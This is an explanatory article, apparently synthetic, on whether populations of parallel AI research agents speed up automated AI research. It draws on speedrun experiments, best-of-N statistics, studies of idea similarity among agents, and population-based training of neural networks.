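# Whether parallel populations of AI agents could speed up automated AI research

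## What a population of research agents is and how its speed-up is measured

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work that people do to improve AI systems: they propose a change to a model or its training, test the change, and decide whether to keep it. Each of these systems is an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor and a GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train neural networks. Because agents are software, a laboratory with enough computing power can run two copies of one, or a thousand. Several agents working at the same time on one research goal form a population, which many sources call a "swarm". A thousand agents should make progress faster than one, but how much faster is hard to say, partly because people measure "faster" in several ways that give different answers.

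### The research loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small, complete example of an agent doing machine-learning research. It has three main files. The first prepares the training text and scores finished models, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains a small language model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by the human.

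The agent reads the code and the results so far, edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise discards it. It repeats this about 12 times an hour, or 100 times a night. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Because the training time is fixed, results can be compared on the same machine but not across machines, since a faster chip does more training in five minutes.

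Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left the agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). The same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that they cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Kahn also records the objection that this is little more than AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have practised for years. But AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose the next trial, whereas an agent can read papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code is needed to test it.

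The agent spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish. The team at SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud GPUs, broke one cycle down into about 30 seconds of editing, five minutes of training, and another 30 seconds of reading the result and planning. Because so many tries fail and the agent is idle for so long, the loop looks easy to split among many workers. Karpathy drew that conclusion immediately and wrote that the next step was to "emulate a research community" instead of a single doctoral student.

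### The NanoGPT speedrun as a test task

A fair test of a population needs a clear score and a known history of human effort. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has both. Contestants train a small language model until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. They all use eight H100 GPUs and the same data, and the fastest training run wins. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, as the record time fell from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

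A second track of the contest fixes the model as well as the data. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights based on its errors) and a few related settings, and they compete on the number of training steps. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a talk about tests by the AI company Prime Intellect.

Researchers had already tested agents on the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* consists of 19 tasks in which an agent receives the code of one human record and has to reproduce the next, sometimes with hints. Starting agents from the current record is harder, because there is no next record to reproduce. METR lists several ways in which even this harder version falls short as a stand-in for AI research. Useful ideas may already be in a model's training data. The list of records omits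 failed attempts. Tricks that work on a model of 124 million parameters may fail on one a thousand times larger, although at least one invention from the speedrun, the Muon optimizer, has since been used to train large commercial models.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how far agents got on the optimizer track without a large population. For two weeks, the company let two lead agents work on its idle GPUs. One was Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each could start subagents, which are helper copies given a limited job. The harness capped Codex at six subagents in the first round and 50 later. Together, the two lead agents and their subagents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 GPU time. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the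 human record of 2,990, and Codex reached it in 2,950.

The agents relied heavily on people for ideas. In one round, when Prime Intellect required every proposal to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude's record recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted. Claude found it only because staff had restarted the agent after it stopped working, and the new session fetched the latest submissions. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. More important interventions included making clear early on that the agents should keep improving after each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten the starting score.

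In August 2026, Prime Intellect's follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested agents without the human records. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, all with no internet access and starting from 3,290 steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, well below the May result, though the latest human claim had fallen to 2,600. Agents can therefore make substantial progress without reading the leaderboard. Yet Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The techniques that worked all resembled ideas already in the literature, and the better models stood out by running and interpreting their experiments more carefully.

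### Equal time, equal tokens, equal experiments

Suppose someone reports that four agents beat one on such a task. The claim could rest on any of three comparisons. Both sides may have had the same wall-clock time, in which case the four agents probably used about four times the resources. Both may have had the same token budget, the amount of text the models read and write, which is the usual measure of the resources their thinking uses. Or both may have had the same experiment compute, the GPU time spent on training and testing models, not on the agents' own thinking.

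An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Each agent has its own GPU and runs ten experiments an hour, and each experiment uses 50,000 tokens and five minutes of training. One agent needs 120 experiments to reach a target score. Four agents need 240 in total, because they repeat some of each other's failed experiments.

| | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the target | 12 hours | 6 hours |
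| Experiments | 120 | 240 (60 each) |
| Tokens | 6 million | 12 million |
| GPU time spent training | 10 hours | 20 hours |

If both sides stop after six hours, the population of four agents has reached the target and the single agent is halfway through its experiments. The wall-clock speed-up is the time one agent needs to reach a result divided by the time the population needs, which here is 12/6 = 2. If each side is instead limited to 6 million tokens, the single agent reaches the target, but the four agents run out after 30 experiments each, halfway through their work. A limit of 10 GPU-hours has the same effect, because tokens and GPU time rise together in this example. But if every agent spent another 50,000 tokens per experiment reading the others' notes, the population's token use would double to 24 million while its GPU time stayed at 20 hours.

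Real populations can show similar proportions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time. Ord considers speed the most important reason to use a swarm. Economists call the lost efficiency "stepping on toes" and summarise it in an exponent.

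Experiment compute is the easiest of the three to overlook, but adding more of it can speed up research even with only one agent. In a test, SkyPilot gave a single Claude Code agent 16 GPUs for autoresearch instead of one. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot estimated by simulation that the same agent would have needed about 72 hours with one GPU. The extra GPUs therefore made the agent about nine times as fast, but the run used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72.

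The 72-hour figure is uncertain. It equals the eight hours multiplied by the ratio of experiment rates (about 90 an hour against 10), so the simulation seems to assume that an agent with one GPU would need just as many experiments. SkyPilot's description gives a reason to doubt this. With 16 GPUs, the agent tried six model widths at once, saw the trend and picked the best, but the team thinks that with one GPU it might have tried a single width, seen no gain and moved on.

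Whatever the exact figure, a population of agents should be compared with a single agent that has the same total number of GPUs. If 16 agents with one GPU each finish nine times faster than one agent with one GPU, the result does not show that the 15 extra agents contributed anything, because the extra GPUs alone could explain the speed-up.

The comparison that matters most in practice depends on which resource is scarce. In SkyPilot's run, the tokens cost about $9 and the GPUs about $260. METR ran six agents on the original speedrun, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. At these prices, a population that doubles the tokens but not the experiments costs a little more, while one that doubles the experiments costs nearly twice as much. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so better tools could reduce experiments'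 share of the cost.

The choice of measure can change how even single agents compare. In the July talk, Bakouch showed progress curves for several models over days of work, and said the comparison looked different when plotted against output tokens, because Claude used so many more than the other models. In the August results, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 led on time, experiments and output tokens, which is much stronger evidence than a lead on only one of these measures.

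A useful single-agent baseline is therefore what one agent of the same model achieves on the same task, with a stated budget of time, tokens and experiments. The baseline also needs to be repeated, because when one population run is compared with one single-agent run, luck can easily look like a benefit of using more agents. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model with the same tools ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is nearly the margin by which Claude had beaten the human record in May.

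### Speed and reach

Wall-clock speed-up can be measured only if the single agent eventually succeeds, and some agents don't. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs. If a population of such agents found a real improvement, there would be no single-agent time to divide by. The improvement would be a gain in reach (solving tasks that one agent never solves) rather than in speed.

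Speed and reach need different measurements. Speed is measured by the time taken to hit a fixed target. Reach is measured by how many tasks get solved, or how good the best result becomes, when the single agent has had so much time that more would not help it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) makes a related distinction in simulations of agents working through a web of research steps. Its scores include coverage, the share of steps finished, and the best score, the highest value among the finished steps. A population might well finish more steps in a day and still have no higher best score than a single agent given a long time.

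It is also hard to establish that a single agent would never reach a result. Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps after 24 hours and took almost nine days to get down to 2,726. If a tester had stopped it after one day and a population had then reached 2,900, the population would have appeared to do something that one agent could not, when it had only been faster.

There is some reason to expect that identical agents working in parallel would find improvements faster but not find more kinds of them. METR asks why, if an agent outperforms a human on a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. Its answer is a model in which an agent can find only certain types of improvement, so returns shrink as it uses them up. Copies of one agent would presumably share that limit. The failed novelty round of May fits this model, but it involved only two lead agents and is weak evidence about what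 a large, varied population could find.

Researchers can use many agents in two broad ways. With independent tries, every agent starts from the same point and works alone, and somebody picks the best result. Prime Intellect did this on a small scale in August, when it started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising. With shared discoveries, agents read one another's results and build on them. The May test included a simple version of this, a first-round handoff in which Codex and Claude each wrote down their best directions for the other to follow.

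## Independent agents: the gain from more tries and the loss from similar ideas

The easiest way to use a population of agents is to have each one try the problem separately. Elementary probability gives the value of each extra agent, but the calculation assumes that the tries are statistically independent. Copies of one model can make the same choices even when they work in isolation, because they share the same training.

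### The chance that at least one try succeeds

Suppose each agent makes one independent try at a problem and succeeds with probability p = 5%. All N agents fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is 56% for 16 agents and 96% for 64. Going from one agent to 16 raises the chance by 51 percentage points, and the next 48 agents add another 40.

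These figures also imply a wall-clock speed-up. A single agent that restarts after each failure needs 1/p = 20 tries on average. Sixteen agents that start each try together have a 56% chance of success per round, so they need about 1.8 rounds on average and finish 11 times as fast. Sixty-four agents finish 19 times as fast. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 times, however many agents there are, because at least one try has to finish. At p = 0.1% the limit would be 1,000, so large populations help most on problems that a single agent rarely solves.

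In practice, p varies from problem to problem. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving any in the other half. The average is still 5%, but 16 tries now solve only 41% of the problems, and 64 tries solve 50%. More copies add almost nothing beyond that, since they all fail on the same half.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models answer the same maths and coding problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues in which the model has to repair the code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one try at each and 56% with 250. The best single-try system of the time solved 43%. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 16 tries would have solved 94% of them. Evidently, some issues were easy for it and others were nearly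 or completely out of reach.

Extra tries were still good value. Five tries per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 30% of issues and cost $10.80 in total, while one try per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% and cost $51. However, the gain depended on automatic tests that could identify a working repair. On maths problems without such a test, going from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 83% to 98%, but the usual ways of choosing among the answers, such as majority voting, gained less than one percentage point.

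### The best score among many tries

Much machine-learning research produces a score rather than a pass or a fail, so the gain from more tries depends on how far the best of N scores lies above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is μ + σ·a_N, where a_N is about 1.54 for 10 tries, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, derive a_N from the fact that the best score lies below a given level only if all N scores do. For large N, the best score tends to lie near the level that one try in N exceeds. Because the normal curve falls so steeply, this level rises slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). Going from 10 agents to 100 raises the expected best score by 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73.

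Large populations gain much more when the scores have a heavier upper tail, so that very high scores are less rare. Under an exponential distribution, for example, the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 tries would lie 1.9, 4.2 and 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, so each tenfold increase in tries adds about the same amount. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the best score by a constant factor. A ceiling on the score reduces the gain, because once a few agents are close to it, the others can add almost nothing.

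Wang and colleagues measured these returns with about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks, from formal proofs to GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and on most tasks had 12 hours to raise their scores. For each number of agents, the researchers averaged the best score over every possible subset of the runs. Four of the tasks show how much the returns vary:

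| Task | Average agent | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 100 | Best of 100, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a graph | 52.1 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 2.5 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Speeding up a GPU kernel | 7.27 | 11.21 | 11.77 | 11.83 | 1.4 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 0.9 |

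On the graph task, the normal curve predicts the best score out of 100 almost exactly. On the kernel task, scores piled up just below 12, and hardly any agent after the tenth raised the best score. On the advertising task, failed runs inflated the standard deviation without making high scores any more likely. Scores on the proof task have the heavier upper tail that favours large populations. The average agent filled 3.5% of the gaps, and the best filled 19%.

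Across all 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, and 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100%. The normal curve gives 74% and 90%, which is fairly close for a typical task, but individual tasks varied too widely for it to be a good guide to any one of them. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it predicted a higher best score for 100 agents than any agent reached. This suggests that ceilings were more common than heavy tails, but benchmarks often have built-in limits, such as a maximum of 100 points or the speed of a chip. Open-ended research might contain rare results of far greater value. The figures for 100 agents also come from pools of only about 100 runs, so each depends heavily on the single best run.

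A better model may gain less from repeated runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored high on these tasks, but its scores varied little from run to run, so picking the best run could add little.

Extra agents cost money that a laboratory could instead spend on letting one agent work longer. On the graph task, running two agents for six hours each would have been better than running one agent for 12. The average agent's score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12, while the better of two six-hour agents averaged 57.6. However, the six-hour scores come from agents that expected to have 12 hours, and agents with a shorter deadline might have paced themselves differently.

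*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four parallel agents with one agent that kept going, using the same total token budget, on four tasks. The best score of the four was on average 21% higher than the single agent's on a programming-contest problem and 10% higher on another optimisation problem, and their kernel needed 14% fewer processor cycles. On a version of Karpathy's autoresearch, the parallel agents did no better than the single agent.

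The formula fits these results well. The best of four independent tries should beat the average try by about 1.03 standard deviations, as long as each agent loses little by having only a quarter of the budget. Where four agents beat the single agent, they did so by 0.8 to 1.05 standard deviations of the single agent's scores. On autoresearch, the single-agent runs ended so close together (a standard deviation of 0.003 around a score of 0.980) that picking the best of four could hardly help. But each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the close fit may be partly luck.

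### What similarity costs

To see what happens when tries resemble each other, divide each agent's score into two parts. One part is common to all copies of the model and reflects how well its knowledge and habits suit the problem. The other part is particular to the agent and reflects the choices it happened to make. In symbols, the score of agent i is

μ + σ(√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · E_i),

where S is the common part, E_i is the agent's own part, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Any two scores then have correlation ρ. Because S is the same for everyone, it cannot affect which agent does best, and it averages out to zero over many problems. Only the E_i give the population something to select from, so the expected best is μ + σ√(1 − ρ) · a_N. Similarity shrinks the gain by the factor √(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ = 0.75:

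| Number of tries | Gain if independent | Gain if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A hundred similar agents therefore gain less than ten independent ones, and even a thousand gain only slightly more.

Repeated runs of one model on one task are not enough to estimate ρ. The part of the score common to every run is absorbed into the average, so the runs differ only in the remainder. The standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report come from runs like these. They exclude whatever all copies of Qwen have in common, so they cannot show how much larger the spread would be among agents with different strengths. Estimating ρ would require many problems and several kinds of agent. Most researchers have instead measured how similar agents' ideas are. This is easier, but the similarity has no fixed relation to the correlation between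 the agents' scores.

### How similar the ideas are

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents made similar choices. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which draw images by following rays of light, or compilers that could compile their own code. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

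The choice of project matters more than the choice of branch name because it is much like a researcher's choice of direction. The agents in that test could communicate, so some of the similarity may have come from seeing each other's plans. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and often different underlying models.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared AI and human ideas on a much larger scale. Tang and Yang took 155 research areas in 12 fields, gave agents five papers at a time as a starting point, and collected 219,655 research ideas. They then converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The gap appeared in every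 field except mathematics.

The 7.5% gap may seem small beside the Anthropic cases partly because an average distance can hide many near-duplicates. Two ideas on different topics within an area will be far apart whoever wrote them. Tang and Yang's other results suggest that the AI ideas cluster around similar research questions. Only 10.5% posed a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Agents with the same starting papers would thus mostly work on the same questions with different techniques. This may not matter much for a population trying to lower one score, since the question is fixed, but it matters more when agents also have to decide what is worth studying.

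Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, looked for shared content more directly. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. A language model judged whether proposals shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan with their closest neighbours. A score of 100% means that no proposal shares any of these with its neighbours. Human papers on automated research scored 88%, while proposals by Qwen3.8-27B on the same subject scored 18% when the agents could choose freely what to propose.

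Writing more proposals did little to help. Zhong and colleagues enlarged some populations of 300 proposals by a factor of 3.8 to 17, to match the number of human papers. The proposals' overlap with the ideas in those papers rose slowly and levelled off far below the human papers' overlap with each other. In automated research, a DeepSeek-V4-Flash population as large as the human literature covered 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 for the human papers.

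The pattern extends beyond research. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, also reanalysed five earlier datasets and found that AI ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five.

### Whether more variety gives better results

Different ideas help a population only if some of them work. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether less varied ideas led to worse results, using 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions in which agents can earn medals. Their agents ran on DeepSeek R1 and began each task with up to five drafts. The normal instructions asked for variety and showed the agent its earlier drafts, while the altered instructions asked for similar ideas. With the altered instructions, the share of tasks on which the drafts used no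 more than two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

About half of the decline came from two competitions in converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they could not carry out a plan. Agents of late 2026 are much better programmers than DeepSeek R1 and should need such alternatives less, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues anticipated. They expected variety to matter more for exploring possible solutions as programming improves, but could not test that separately.

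A later experiment, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), ran six kinds of research agent, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks, for a total of 324 runs. It found no significant association between the number of distinct families of solution an agent tried and its final result. Successful runs tended to move far from the starting code along a few directions. An earlier study, also called *FML-bench* (2025), found that more varied exploration was associated with better results on several tasks, with correlations as high as 0.84, but on others the correlation was slightly negative.

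These results are easier to reconcile if we separate variety within a run from variety between runs. An agent that keeps changing direction may never develop any idea far enough to make it work, which would explain why focused runs did well. A population can have both focus and variety if each agent sticks to one direction and the directions differ. The experiments by Zou and colleagues measured how varied each agent's own search was, so they did not test such a population.

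### Different models, prompts, topics and histories

The obvious way to make agents less alike is to use several models. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. Ideas from different agent frameworks (the software that organises how an agent plans and revises its work) were 0.572 apart. In a separate study of multi-agent systems, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), agents' outputs became steadily less similar as the mix of agents became more varied.

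Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on one collection of tests and found that when both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes. Answering test questions is very different from doing research, but the result is a reason to doubt that models from three companies would work as three independent researchers.

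Asking agents for originality does not seem to be enough to make their ideas differ. One of the frameworks that Tang and Yang tested, Agent Laboratory, tells its agents to produce ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the least spread out of the five frameworks, at 0.541, slightly below the 0.546 of a plain request for one novel idea. Copies that all receive the same instruction to be original may depart from the literature in the same direction. The instructions in the MLE-bench experiment gave an agent more information, because they showed it its earlier drafts when asking for a different one.

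Giving each agent a different topic has a much larger effect. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics, the diversity score of Qwen's proposals on automated research rose from 18% to 59%. When they gave every agent the same map of the field, showing which tasks and methods were crowded, the score reached only 22%. Assigning topics and also letting agents read proposals from an earlier round raised it to 64%. With this combined method, one model, K2 Horizon, came within half a percentage point of the human level in machine-learning systems.

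Assigned topics had much less effect on the substance of the proposals. Agents with a topic chose many of the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This need not be a fault, since a population might find good ideas that people have missed. To check, the researchers had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the expected success of human papers at 71, proposals that shared an idea with a human paper at 54, and other proposals at 47. The unusual ideas were therefore weaker on average, but the best ideas matter more than the average if a population can test them all.

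Giving agents different roles, like giving them different topics, can make their ideas more varied, and there is some evidence that it also improves results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that optimise GPU kernels and do other research tasks. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced kernels with 1.9 to 27.5% lower latency (running time) than agents exploring independently. That difference combines the effects of roles and sharing. The advantage over agents that shared experience but had no roles was 1.3 to 33.9%, and it appeared in all seven combinations of task and model, so the roles themselves seem to help.

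Giving agents different histories has had mixed success in making their ideas differ. In a small pilot, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) asked Claude Haiku to suggest one research direction for each of 24 people working on AI, based on each person's background. The model still suggested some ideas for more than one person. A short description of someone's past work may be too little to change how a model approaches a field.

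An agent's own history can also limit its progress. In the programming-contest runs by Tan and colleagues, a single agent's edits shrank from around 100 lines to a few as its record of past attempts grew. The researchers gave 30 more proposals each to four parallel agents that had stopped making much progress. The agents gained 1.9% with their histories intact, and 7.0% at about half the cost with everything except the best solution erased. Clearing the record made each agent more likely to attempt large changes, but it did not make the four agents different from one another.

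These remedies change only what agents read. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks changing the underlying models could eventually achieve much more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) accepts that the similarity of today's copies is a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he argues that neural networks are far easier to reshape than human brains, so further training, and models that keep learning from their own work, should in time allow AI teams more varied than any human team. The experiments with prompts and topics do not contradict this prediction, because none of them trained agents to differ.

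The formula for similar tries gives a rough estimate of how much such training would help. Lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5 would raise the expected best of 10 agents by 0.32 standard deviations and the expected best of 100 by 0.52. A laboratory with 100 agents would therefore still benefit if the training lowered their average quality by up to half a standard deviation, while one with 10 agents would benefit only if the drop were less than about a third.

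## Population-based training: copying the best while training continues

When agents work independently, nobody picks a winner until they have all finished, so an agent that starts badly still uses its full share of time and computing power. In population-based training (PBT), many neural networks train at the same time, and at regular intervals the weak ones copy the strong ones and continue from there. These are networks in training, not language-model agents that plan experiments. But PBT is the simplest case in which members of a population build on each other's progress, and researchers have compared it with independent training at equal compute for several population sizes.

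### The algorithm

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Somebody also has to choose settings (usually called hyperparameters) such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Poor settings can ruin a run, and the best settings often change as training goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjust the settings during training. One version of their algorithm works like this:

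```
start N networks with random weights and random settings
for each network, in parallel, until training ends:
    train for a fixed number of steps with the current settings
    measure the score
    if the score is in the bottom 20% of the population:
        copy the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20%
        multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random
return the network with the highest score
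```

Each network saves its weights, settings and latest score in shared storage, where the others can read them. The population therefore needs no central process to direct it, and no network has to wait for the rest.

The following example uses invented numbers. Four networks each have one setting, the learning rate. Because there are so few networks, the weakest just copies the strongest.

| Network | Learning rate at the start | Score at step 1,000 | Learning rate from step 1,000 | Score at step 2,000 |
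|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 52 | 0.01 | 57 |
| B | 0.003 | 60 | 0.003 | 66 |
| C | 0.001 | 47 | 0.001 | 55 |
| D | 0.0001 | 31 | 0.0024 | 68 |

At step 1,000, D replaces its weights with B's and sets its learning rate to 0.8 times B's. It continues from a score of 60 instead of 31, and by step 2,000 it has overtaken B. C is now the weakest, so it copies D and changes the rate again, say to 0.0019. If C has the highest score at the end, its weights will have been trained at 0.003, then 0.0024, then 0.0019. The population has then found a falling schedule of learning rates in the time of one training run.

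### What copying adds to independent tries

Finding such a schedule through independent tries would take far more runs. If the learning rate can take five values and change at ten points, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible schedules. PBT tests one short stretch at a time and builds on the stretches that worked. In a translation experiment, it found a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had tuned by hand. It also varied dropout, the share of a network's connections that training switches off at random, in a pattern people would be unlikely to try. It raised dropout almost tenfold, brought it back down, then slowly raised it again.

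Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of networks training for the same number of steps without copying. In the three game experiments, the baseline was a random search over settings. In the other two experiments, the baseline used carefully tuned schedules.

| Task | Networks | Without copying | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes and memory tasks) | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
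| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score, higher is better) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

Networks trained throughout with the settings that PBT had reached by the end of an earlier run did worse than networks trained with full PBT, so the gains did not come only from finding good settings. Copying only the weights, or only the settings, also did worse than copying both.

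Copying weights helps partly because it spreads good luck. In a simple model of this effect, training has K intervals, and in each one a network's score rises by a fixed amount plus a random amount with standard deviation s. If N networks train independently, each network's good and bad intervals partly cancel, and the best final score is about a_N·s·√K above the average, where a_N is the expected best of N tries in standard deviations. If every network copies the leader after each interval, the population keeps the best of N random amounts every time and finishes a_N·s·K above that average. With 16 intervals, copying makes the gain over the average four times as large. PBT copies less aggressively than the networks in this model, which also assumes that an early lead is never a disadvantage later. That assumption is often false.

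Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) tested this effect directly in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They fixed every setting at its default value and let 32 networks copy only weights while learning to control simulated robots. On two of the robots, the population still beat 32 independent networks.

The best-known use of PBT is in Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, which *Science* published in 2019. The researchers trained 30 networks to play capture the flag in Quake III, using only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. PBT adjusted each network's learning rate and the internal rewards it received for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. The trained networks won more often than strong human players, and a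 pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than a pair of networks. After 12 hours of practice, two professional game testers won 25% of their games against the networks.

This success does not show how much copying contributed, because the population also supplied the teammates and opponents that each network practised with, and the networks had a new kind of memory. The comparisons at equal compute give clearer evidence of copying's effect.

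### How population size matters

The Atari experiment is the most useful here, because Jaderberg and colleagues repeated it with four population sizes. The table shows the best network's score without copying and with PBT, averaged over three runs.

| Networks | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro | Average gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,742 → 1,511 | 3,970 → 4,110 | 5,635 → 5,509 | 1,838 → 1,958 | −1% |
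| 20 | 1,645 → 2,454 | 3,884 → 4,202 | 5,280 → 5,714 | 1,881 → 2,213 | 21% |
| 40 | 1,947 → 2,752 | 4,018 → 4,481 | 6,177 → 8,124 | 2,079 → 2,228 | 23% |
| 80 | 2,055 → 3,018 | 4,279 → 5,386 | 6,506 → 9,001 | 2,166 → 2,292 | 29% |

With ten networks, copying gave no benefit on average, but it increased the gain from adding more networks. Going from 10 networks to 80 raised scores by an average of 15% without copying and 53% with it. Forty networks with PBT beat 80 independent ones in all four games, using half the compute.

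The returns still diminished, with successive doublings of the PBT population raising scores by about 20%, 15% and 11%. These numbers are rough because each is based on only three runs, but other experiments followed a similar pattern. In preliminary tests, Doulazmi and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 networks helped considerably, but going beyond 32 helped less.

The population size at which returns flatten probably depends on how much there is to search. These experiments tuned only two or three settings, but a research agent can change any line of a training program, so the results do not imply that 40 agents would be enough.

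A larger population improves the result of PBT but does not shorten the run. PBT takes about as long as training one network, whether the population has 10 members or 80. It is faster than sequential tuning, in which each full training run has to finish before the next can use its result.

### Greed and its repairs

PBT selects networks on their current score, so it favours changes that help immediately. For example, lowering the learning rate usually gives a quick improvement, because the network stops overshooting and settles into the best solution nearby. But the network can then no longer move far enough to find a better solution elsewhere. Good schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of the run, while PBT tends to cut it early. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) compared PBT with a hand-tuned schedule on ImageNet, a standard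 test of image recognition. Networks trained with schedules found by PBT classified 71.7% of images correctly, against 76.6% with the hand-tuned schedule.

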